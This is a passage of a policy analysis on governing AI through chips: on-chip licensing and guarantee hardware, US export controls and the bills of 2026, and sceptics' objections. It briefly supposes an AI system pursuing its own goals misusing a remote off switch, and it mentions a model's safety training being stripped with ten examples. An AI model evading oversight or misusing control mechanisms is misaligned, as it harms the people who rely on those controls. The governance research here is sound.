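Each copy, called a security block, has an allowance that starts at zero whenever the power comes on. To add to it, the block generates a random number and sends it out, and the licensing body signs a reply that works only for that number. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as steering data left or right. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits packed around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000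 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

To Ansari, that budget looks tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that defending a small cryptographic circuit against attacks such as measuring its power use takes extra space and design effort.

In Petrie's main version, the chip needs only the licensing body's public key, so it holds no secret worth stealing. But a thief with the body's private key could unlock every chip, and an attacker who destroyed all copies of that key would permanently disable every chip. Petrie proposes requiring several independent bodies to sign together, giving different batches of chips different keys, and storing backups in several places. These sensible precautions do not fully answer Reber's complaint about a single point of failure, because all the chips in a batch would still depend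 on one set of keys.

### How close the designs are to working

Ansari graded 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Six received two grades for different versions, so the table has 26 entries.

| Grade | Meaning | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | 8 | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Location checks in software, chip registries |
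| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | 8 | Training records, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | 3 | Approval of each training run by several parties, on-chip networking limits |

Ansari then matched mechanisms to purposes. A government regulating its own companies can do a lot with tools from the top of the table, such as cloud providers' records and customer identity checks. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that does not depend on trust. He rates on-chip metering, training records, guarantee processors and off-switches as strong fits for such a treaty, but all of them still require research and development. He reports that nobody has yet fabricated the guarantee-processor or off-switch designs, or tested them against physical attack.

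The mismatch has exceptions. Physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment also suit a treaty. States could begin inspections now, and the equipment controls partly exist already. The grades are one author's reading of published work, so they would miss anything that firms or intelligence agencies have developed in secret.

### Why a chip firm might build them

Chip firms have limited their own products before, for commercial reasons. Intel sold server processors under the name Intel On Demand, with some features locked until the customer paid. According to Ansari, the RAND researchers saw a resemblance to offline licensing, though in their version an unlicensed GPU would slow to 1% of its normal performance. Intel's example shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with locks in them, but it is little evidence that the locks would withstand a hostile government's attempts to break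 them.

Nvidia's experience is less encouraging. In 2021 it limited how well some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Shavit cites the limit as a precedent for enforcing rules through firmware, but miners could profit from breaking it and later found ways round it. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler, because a chip can count clock cycles without identifying what it is computing. That advantage does not extend to rules about particular kinds of training, which require the chip to distinguish one computation from another, as the mining limit did.

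Advocates hope to give firms a commercial reason to try again. *Secure, Governable Chips*, IAPS's summary of a CNAS report on which the institute collaborated, calls for the Commerce Department to use advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before anyone has made it. It also calls for an interagency group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to coordinate policy. A later CNAS paper (2024) proposes conditional export licensing, under which the government would define a set of security features and exempt chips that had them from new export restrictions.

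That offer would appeal to a firm that has lost billions of dollars in sales to export rules. But the new buyers would be in countries Washington distrusts, and they have the most to fear from a chip that needs someone else's permission to run. China's reaction when location checks were only proposed suggests that some of these buyers would refuse.

### Abuse by whoever holds the keys

Anyone who can withhold licences can cripple a company or a university for reasons unrelated to safety. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that compute governance could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments, and that hackers, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, might misuse a remote off switch.

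Advocates reply that no single party needs to control the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which changing the rules requires signatures from many states. Any one of several major states can license a chip to keep running, so disabling it requires all of them to agree.

This would protect a company whose own government stood by it, but not a small country that all the major powers wanted to punish. It also conflicts with export control. If China were among the states that could issue licences, it could license smuggled chips, and if it were not, it would have little reason to accept the scheme. If changing the rules required many signatures, a state that had secretly found a way round them could refuse to sign the fix and remain the only one free of them. The study concedes that this possibility alone might make enforced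 rules unacceptable to key states.

Its other safeguard is a minimum amount of computing that nobody can take away. A device could run anything if it confirmed that it belonged to a small cluster with slow outside connections. Approval for certain harmless work, such as running a model already judged safe, would be irrevocable. The system would not cover individuals' phones and computers.

The replies work best for devices that only report, because the owner always knows what the device is proving and can refuse to prove it, though refusing may bring penalties. For devices that enforce rules, the protection is only as good as the institution that holds the keys, and no such institution exists.

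### The years a new design takes

The other common objection is that the hardware would arrive too late. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that if a manufacturer built guarantees into its new accelerators, those chips would displace the old ones at the forefront of AI between 3.7 and 7.9 years after work began. CNAS, which Ansari cites, allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to come into wide use. Ansari fears that the opportunity may pass first, because he thinks the concentration of chipmaking, which lets a few governments insist on new features, could start to erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. More efficient training may also reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

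Petrie and Aarne reply that governments need not wait for new silicon, and describe three quicker routes:

- **Retrofitted hardware.** A data centre could replace the network card that carries data between servers with one that also acts as a guarantee processor. Amazon already puts its own network cards into Nvidia's NVL72 systems.
- **Firmware.** An update could turn a processor already on the accelerator to the same purpose.
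- **Software.** Programs on the server could produce signed records of training, using the confidential computing features that some chips already have.

Tamper-evident seals and cameras, familiar from nuclear inspections, could make up for some of the missing physical security.

Each route has a weakness. An added card may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than a circuit on the same chip would be. An attacker can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware by disturbing its voltage at the right moment. Software can document what a developer did on a machine but cannot stop the developer from running something else. Petrie and Aarne think this level of security might be enough for regulation within one country, where a large effort to defeat the checks would be hard to hide. They see it as a stopgap between rival states while better hardware is developed.

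The quicker routes also differ in how much they depend on the chip firms. Nvidia must sign any firmware change to its GPUs, so it could delay or refuse one. Another manufacturer could supply a replacement network card, so that is the most likely route for a government whose chip suppliers will not cooperate.

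## The view that the law should keep advanced chips from China

Some American politicians and campaigners think that keeping advanced chips out of China matters more than any feature a chip firm could add, and they want Congress to require the government to refuse export licences for those chips. A government can refuse a licence today, without waiting for new hardware. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, summed up the programme as sending China neither chips nor the equipment to make them, and tagging every chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it went to.

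### Why chips decide who leads

Chinese technology founders have said that computing power, rather than money or engineers, is the main limit on their growth, according to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a hard line on American adversaries, quotes Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, who said the American advantage in compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. It also cites Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap will reach 17 times by 2027, when Huawei would need to make and power 17 chips to match one American chip.

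Exports could close much of that gap quickly. FDD Action estimates that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would have given it more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Exports have not come close to that number. China left 600,000 H200s, a fifth as many, waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia has since stopped the sales. But the estimate explains why the bills' sponsors object even to the H200, which is still better than anything Huawei can supply in quantity.

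### How a lead could buy time for safety

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a safety argument for keeping advanced chips from China in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that withholding chips and chipmaking equipment would slow autocracies for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully.

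On this view, a developer can be cautious only if no competitor is close behind. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and export controls extend that lead to 14 months. The Americans could then spend six more months testing a model before release and still be eight months ahead. Without the controls, the same six months would cut their lead to two months, and they would probably skip some of the tests.

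The argument holds only if the controls slow China, which is disputed, and the leader spends the extra time on safety. The second condition gets too little attention. A developer 14 months ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only two months ahead of another American company, and its lead over China does not ease that competition. American developers would have to agree to wait for each other, or a law would have to require it, which the export bills do not.

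Most of the bills' supporters want the lead for other reasons. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, says in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority". His bill would also require the administration to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". FDD Action wants to keep American chips out of systems that serve China's military and intelligence services, and to have American customers served first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund focuses on smuggling.

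For now, these aims lead to the same votes, but they could conflict if the United States and China negotiated limits on AI. Someone who fears an accident would want both countries to slow down, while someone who wants military superiority would want only China to. The aims also suggest different attitudes to American developers. Advocates of compute governance want chips to help check what every developer does, including American ones. The denial bills cover where chips are and who uses them, so an American company could train a dangerous model on licensed chips without breaking their rules.

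### Why sponsors do not trust sellers to police themselves

Huang's Senate testimony of 3 December gave the sponsors some of their best evidence. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China after Nvidia has sold the chips to computer manufacturers. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Huang said that knowing the end users was a real problem because "obviously they're not my customers".

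He also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. That may well be true, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But a seller that asks few questions could truthfully say the same. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, and had learned of some of its affiliates from recent press reports. The sponsors can make their case without proving bad faith, because a firm that earns money on every sale and sees little beyond its first buyer has weak reasons to look further and limited means of doing so.

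### The rules on sales to China

Policy on direct sales has changed several times. The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China in 2022. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. In December it announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, subject to the 25% tariff.

The rule that followed in January 2026 allows case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, ABC News notes. The text in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions:

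- The final recipient must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- A qualified outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips match the description in the licence application.
- The applicant must list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent company has its headquarters there.

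The administration still refuses to let China have faster chips, including Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, but it took in $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, about 2% of its total revenue.

A Chinese company cannot avoid the licence by buying through a foreign subsidiary. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026, in which BIS confirmed that a requirement dating from November 2023 still covers such subsidiaries wherever they operate. "D:5" is the export regulations' label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Because the requirement depends on who owns the buyer, it does not address the case where a company with no Chinese parent buys the chips, keeps them in its own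 building and lets a Chinese laboratory use them over the internet.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once while the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

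According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the central provision requires a licence to supply covered chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

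TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The limit is therefore about 758 H200s, or about 333 of the faster B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000.

This is a low limit for training. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, and the forbidden training run in Shavit's example needed roughly 3,800 H100s for 30 days. A laboratory with 757 H100s, just under the limit, would need about five months for the same run.

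The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that buyers there may divert them. It exempts buyers and users with a US headquarters or parent, though the exporter must report these sales.

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants to buy 2,000 H200s and rent 1,000 of them to a laboratory headquartered in Beijing. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer is not American. It also needs one because of the tenant, since 1,000 H200s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is over the limit. If the buyer were the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, the supplier would need a licence only because of the tenant.

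Now suppose the company already owns its chips and rents only 700 of them to the laboratory, for a TPP of about 11.1 million, which is below the limit of 12 million. Renting out 60 more would take the total past the limit, and the company would need a licence for the change of use, even though the chips never leave the building. This applies to whoever holds the chips, including someone who had no part in the original export. If the company runs two sites as one system, it must count the TPP that both provide. A company that was already over the limit before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

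The laboratory could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. It could not easily train one very large model this way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. But it could use them to answer users' requests or to produce the huge numbers of attempts that much current training relies on. The limit therefore restricts large clusters more effectively than a Chinese developer's total compute.

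A supplier's duty also depends heavily on what it knows. US export regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and wilfully avoiding the facts can be evidence of that awareness, so a chip firm can't protect itself by refusing to ask. But Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to the Malaysian company, which signs up the Chinese tenant a year later. Nvidia may have had no reason to suspect anything when it shipped the chips. Once the tenant signs up, the duty falls on the Malaysian company, and American officials have to find out what it is doing.

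### Chip factories and model weights

The rule also covers companies that manufacture and package chips for others. Under earlier regulations, a factory that receives a design for an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer or the factory can show otherwise. Without this presumption, a Chinese designer could describe an accelerator as something harmless and order it from a foreign factory. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This matters most to Intel, the only one of the four American firms with factories that take outside orders.

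The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to set up a worldwide system of tiered licensing. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The cancelled parts include a control on exporting the parameters of certain AI models. Dropping that control is odd for anyone who wants to use a lead to gain time, because a rival that obtains a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

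### Three bills in the defence package

A president can loosen rules like these as quickly as BIS issued them. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms in November, but that documents also show the administration approving very large chip sales to Chinese companies. The sponsors of three bills want limits that only an act of Congress could undo. They are attaching the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

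| Bill | Who must act | What it would require | How negotiators softened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Commerce Department, when firms apply for licences | No Blackwell-class chips for China and other countries of concern for 18 months; notice to Congress 30 days before it licenses other advanced chips | The ban was originally two years |
| Chip Security Act | Commerce Department, and firms that export AI chips | Checks on whether exported chips have been diverted | The deadline for the checks went from 180 days to a year |
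| MATCH Act | Makers of chipmaking equipment, and allied governments | Limits on selling and servicing equipment in China; allies have 150 days to align their own controls | Servicing restricted equipment would need US permission, where an earlier version banned it |

Senators Banks and Warren introduced the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act in April 2026 with bipartisan support, including two more senators from each party. The administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so the bill's ban would mostly write existing policy into law. But it would also prevent any president from reversing that policy for 18 months.

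H200 sales would still be subject to case-by-case review, with new conditions. Before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of those chips to American customers, and Congress would have 30 days to try to block the sale. The bill would also speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies. According to Faisal, the version in the defence package also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which would put the idea behind the November rule into statute.

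The Chip Security Act would put more work on chip designers. An early draft, *Chip Security Act* (2025), exempts companies that only fabricate chips, so its duties would fall on Nvidia or AMD but not on TSMC. A licensed exporter would have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that someone other than the approved user had it, or that anyone had tampered with it.

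The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. Some people worried about AI safety think it is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the on-site audits the bill accepts need only be "periodic", whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. A data centre with notice of a visit can move the evidence. Rehman also thinks some of the bill's deadlines could come after the AI systems it ought to guard against have arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about audits is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by making visits unannounced.

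**The MATCH Act** is aimed at equipment makers such as ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It places no duty on the four chip firms. It is also the sponsors' answer to Huang's warning that export controls give Huawei a protected market. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, supports all three bills. Its reasoning, which Rocco sets out in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, is that China can cancel out the benefit of the controls on American chips if it can buy the equipment to build its own advanced ones. If the act worked, it would keep Huawei's suppliers short of capacity, which would protect Nvidia and AMD from a competitor while the other two bills restricted the two American firms' sales.

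On 4 December 2026, all three bills were close to passing, but none was law. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that they would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that Senate leaders add to the defence bill. Democrats were then blocking debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

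House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the three measures in the final package. The last person left to persuade was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days, but both chambers and the president would still have to approve it.

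### Lost sales

Opponents say the bills would damage an industry the United States depends on. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues for a defence bill without provisions that would harm AI chip companies. Nvidia fought a similar measure last year. A ban on Blackwell sales to China would cost the firms little at first, since they can't make those sales now, but it would end the chance that Washington might later allow them. The requirements that apply outside China could cost more, because they would add delay and paperwork in markets where American firms do sell. Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own monitoring software, which suggests that some buyers would also resist checks required by law.

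FDD Action replies that while demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a chip that does not go to China goes to someone else, so the firm still makes a sale. This argument is convincing while the shortage lasts, but would be much less so if demand fell and factories had spare capacity.

The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act makes a more ambitious claim, that verification could increase exports. It opens by saying that chips with security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more countries. The United States now limits sales to a country like Malaysia partly because it cannot tell which chips will stay there. If it could, it might approve more of them. The draft tells the Commerce Secretary to consider faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms, and to report to Congress each year with any recommendations for loosening the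 rules on chips that meet the standard. But it does not require anyone to loosen them, so a chip firm would have to pay for the checks first and trust a later administration to reward it with easier exports.

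## The sceptics' view that chips are the wrong place to govern AI

Export controls and on-chip checks are based on the assumption that whoever controls the chips can control how AI develops. Sceptics doubt that chips give such control, or fear that they do. They would treat Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm as ordinary suppliers that sell sound products and obey the same laws as other firms. They would seek safety through rules on AI products and better defences for systems that attackers might target with AI. Some would reform controls that others would drop. One of the fullest lists of ways chip controls could fail comes from a supporter of such controls, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

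### Falling compute requirements

Each year, better algorithms and training data let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts that if this continues, chip-based control will probably become infeasible eventually, for example if a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

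How soon that might happen depends on how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls, which researchers know only roughly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate from the abilities, training compute and release dates of existing models. Its central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, but its range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, a run of fixed size would achieve as much in three years as a run 216 times larger does today. A developer who used 10^25 operations in late 2029 would get a model that would take about 2 × 10^27 operations to train today. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Matching the 30-day run in Shavit's example, which needs roughly 3,800 H100s now, would take about 18 H100s in late 2029.

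Other estimates differ widely. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5-fold a year, though the main one measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and its headline figure of 60-fold depends partly on subjective weights.

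| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain after three years | H100s needed then to match the 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 16 times | About 240 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 216 times | About 18 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1,000 times | About 4 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 216,000 times | One, for about 13 hours |

The best reply is that people with few chips may not get efficiency gains this large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Their results, combined with published estimates for the innovations they did not test, accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

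Most of the rest seemed to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If that pattern holds, a group with 18 chips gains much less from new algorithms than a laboratory with 100,000.

The evidence for this is limited, though. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also leave out most of the gains from better data, which may be the larger part. A stronger model can supply such data. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. A developer with few chips can thus benefit from someone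 else's large training run.

Supporters can also reply that the most advanced models keep using more compute. The compute used to train them has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continues, the largest training runs will use 125 times as much compute in three years, and their developers will have the better algorithms too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 80–90% of the differences in performance among leading models to training compute.

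So chips still strongly affect who reaches a new ability first, but they have much less effect on who can reach it a few years later. Chip controls can still help a government delay the first dangerous model, but it probably can't rely on them to keep such models scarce for a decade.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Some laws use training compute to pick out models that need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the best-known critique of such thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute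 and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to work.

Hooker bases her case partly on small models that keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters, and the best scores for small models on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits cleaner data and better training methods. But parameter count doesn't determine training compute, because a developer can train a small model for longer on more data. These comparisons therefore show that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, but they are weaker evidence that training compute is a poor guide too.

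Hooker's point about what happens after training is stronger. A model can reason at length before answering, or produce many answers and choose the best. Hooker cites estimates that a group of such techniques produces a 5- to 20-fold gain, none of which is included in the count of training operations. This extra reasoning still uses chips, however. Barnett suggests that if dangerous abilities require a great deal of it, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and governments could already be monitoring those.

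Developers can also game a threshold. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that a developer could avoid it by keeping those sequences below half of the training data. One biological model exceeded the threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones.

Developers could also get around compute rules by spreading training over many sites. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data centres to check a customer's identity only if the customer used enough compute to train a model the bill covered. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that decentralised training undermines such rules, because a customer could split a run into parts that each stay below the limit. Splitting the work also makes monitoring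 harder. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but is less accurate when the work is spread across several cloud providers.

Barnett lists possible countermeasures. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or assign intelligence agencies to the search. Each would probably make a large run harder to hide, but would also bring more ordinary computing under surveillance, which other sceptics fear.

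Defenders of thresholds see compute as a first filter, not a precise measure of danger. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treat it as one tool among many, to be combined with tests of what a model can do. In their view, crossing a threshold only means that someone should look at the model more closely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

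Hooker's own proposals are similar. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The case for adjustment is strong. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold will then cover many routine models and miss dangerous ones trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

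### Power over other people's computing

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip and demanded documents. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator said unnamed American security experts had revealed that the chip could be tracked and disabled remotely. Nvidia denied this, and nobody has published evidence for it.

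The accusation also served China's interest in promoting its own chips, so it is poor evidence about the H20, though it is better evidence that control over chips creates distrust. A country that runs its banks and hospitals on foreign chips has to trust the manufacturer and the manufacturer's government, because it cannot easily inspect billions of transistors.

CPO Magazine also describes a case that illustrates the fear of hijacked access better than Nvidia's own example, the Clipper Chip. The security company RSA accepted a $10 million contract from the US National Security Agency to put Dual EC, a component with a backdoor, into some of its products. In 2015 investigators found malicious code in firewall products, which suggested that hackers, possibly backed by the Chinese government, had turned Dual EC into their own spying tool.

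Vinicius Santana Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, extends the argument from secret access to dependence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries host public cloud centres with GPUs, and China and the United States together have nearly as many of these centres as all other countries combined. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Most countries can't train an advanced model, so downloading an open-weight one is among their few ways to run AI under their own control. If governments restrict such models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unsupervised foreign providers.

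He nevertheless favours safeguards in chips, including remote attestation and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. He wants them placed under an international body with a role like the IAEA's, so that no single state or company holds the controls. This is the best reply to the argument about power, because it accepts the danger and tries to deal with it through shared control. Supporters could add that power over computing is already concentrated, since a few firms would still decide who gets scarce accelerators if governments dropped every chip control.

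Gomes's solution has two weaknesses. The country with three-quarters of the computing power has the least reason to share control of it. His safeguards may also miss the misuse he worries about most. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. He proposes limiting how much computing chips can do if they do not attest to their work, but the limit would have to be extremely low to stop such tampering.

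### Resilience instead of restriction

If capable models are going to spread anyway, society needs to withstand their misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to stay widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already noted that many approaches to AI risk concentrate on how developers build and release dangerous capabilities, and proposed that society also prepare for those capabilities once they exist.

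Kapoor and Narayanan give the fullest version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their main evidence comes from computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, automated their testing and installed fixes faster, and governments did not ration computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders gained from them because they know their own systems best.

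The same approach to biological weapons would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying experts to look for gaps. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They argue that restriction relies on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it and leave society unprepared.

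Resilience also covers failures in ordinary use, which chip controls do little to prevent. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests, but in use missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. Limits on accelerators would not have prevented this, but better testing in hospitals might have.

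Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is not good at. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Until defences catch up, even a few months' delay could be valuable, and chip controls might provide it.

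Resilience also protects less well against loss of control than against misuse. Patching works because the first attacks leave most of society intact and able to learn from them. Barnett is concerned with models that could cause irreversible harm, or speed up AI research enough to produce such models. Anyone who thinks such models are likely has good reason to want restrictions on training, however well hospitals and power grids defend themselves, because copies of a finished model are so hard to trace.

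### Which arguments count against export controls

The fear of remote shutdown and hidden access is an objection only to features built into chips. Refusing an export licence stops a buyer from getting new chips but does not affect those already in its data centre. Dependence is a problem with both policies, because a country that relies on American chips is vulnerable if Washington blocks their sale.

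Falling compute requirements also weaken both. The licensing limit of November 2026 is about 758 H200s, and a laboratory with that many chips would currently need about five months to complete Shavit's 30-day run. If requirements fall sixfold a year, the same number of chips could train an equally capable model in 30 days about 11 months from now. At Tadepalli's slower rate, this would become possible in about 21 months. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve its effect.

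Better methods of training models across many sites would weaken the rule further, because a laboratory could combine chips rented from several unconnected companies. These methods would also weaken on-chip networking limits such as RAND's "Fixed Set".

Hooker's critique applies mainly to rules that count training operations, including any that a government might load into a guarantee processor. It applies less to a refusal to sell chips, because that deprives the buyer of compute for long reasoning as well as for training.

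The resilience argument counts against relying on either policy as a main defence, but its advocates object much less to export controls. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call these controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. They doubt that the controls keep dangerous abilities scarce for long, because by their estimate publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones.

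## Can a chip prove where it is and what it is doing?

Supporters of location checks claim that chips already in data centres could prove where they are after a software update. The industry replies that nobody has tested this properly. Both arguments have some merit. Nvidia's recent accelerators can prove which chip they are and which firmware they run, and timed signals can then show that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a known place. It is much harder to show who is using the chip, or for what. All these proofs also rely on a secret key inside the chip, which a smuggler who has the chip can try to extract.

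### How a chip proves its identity

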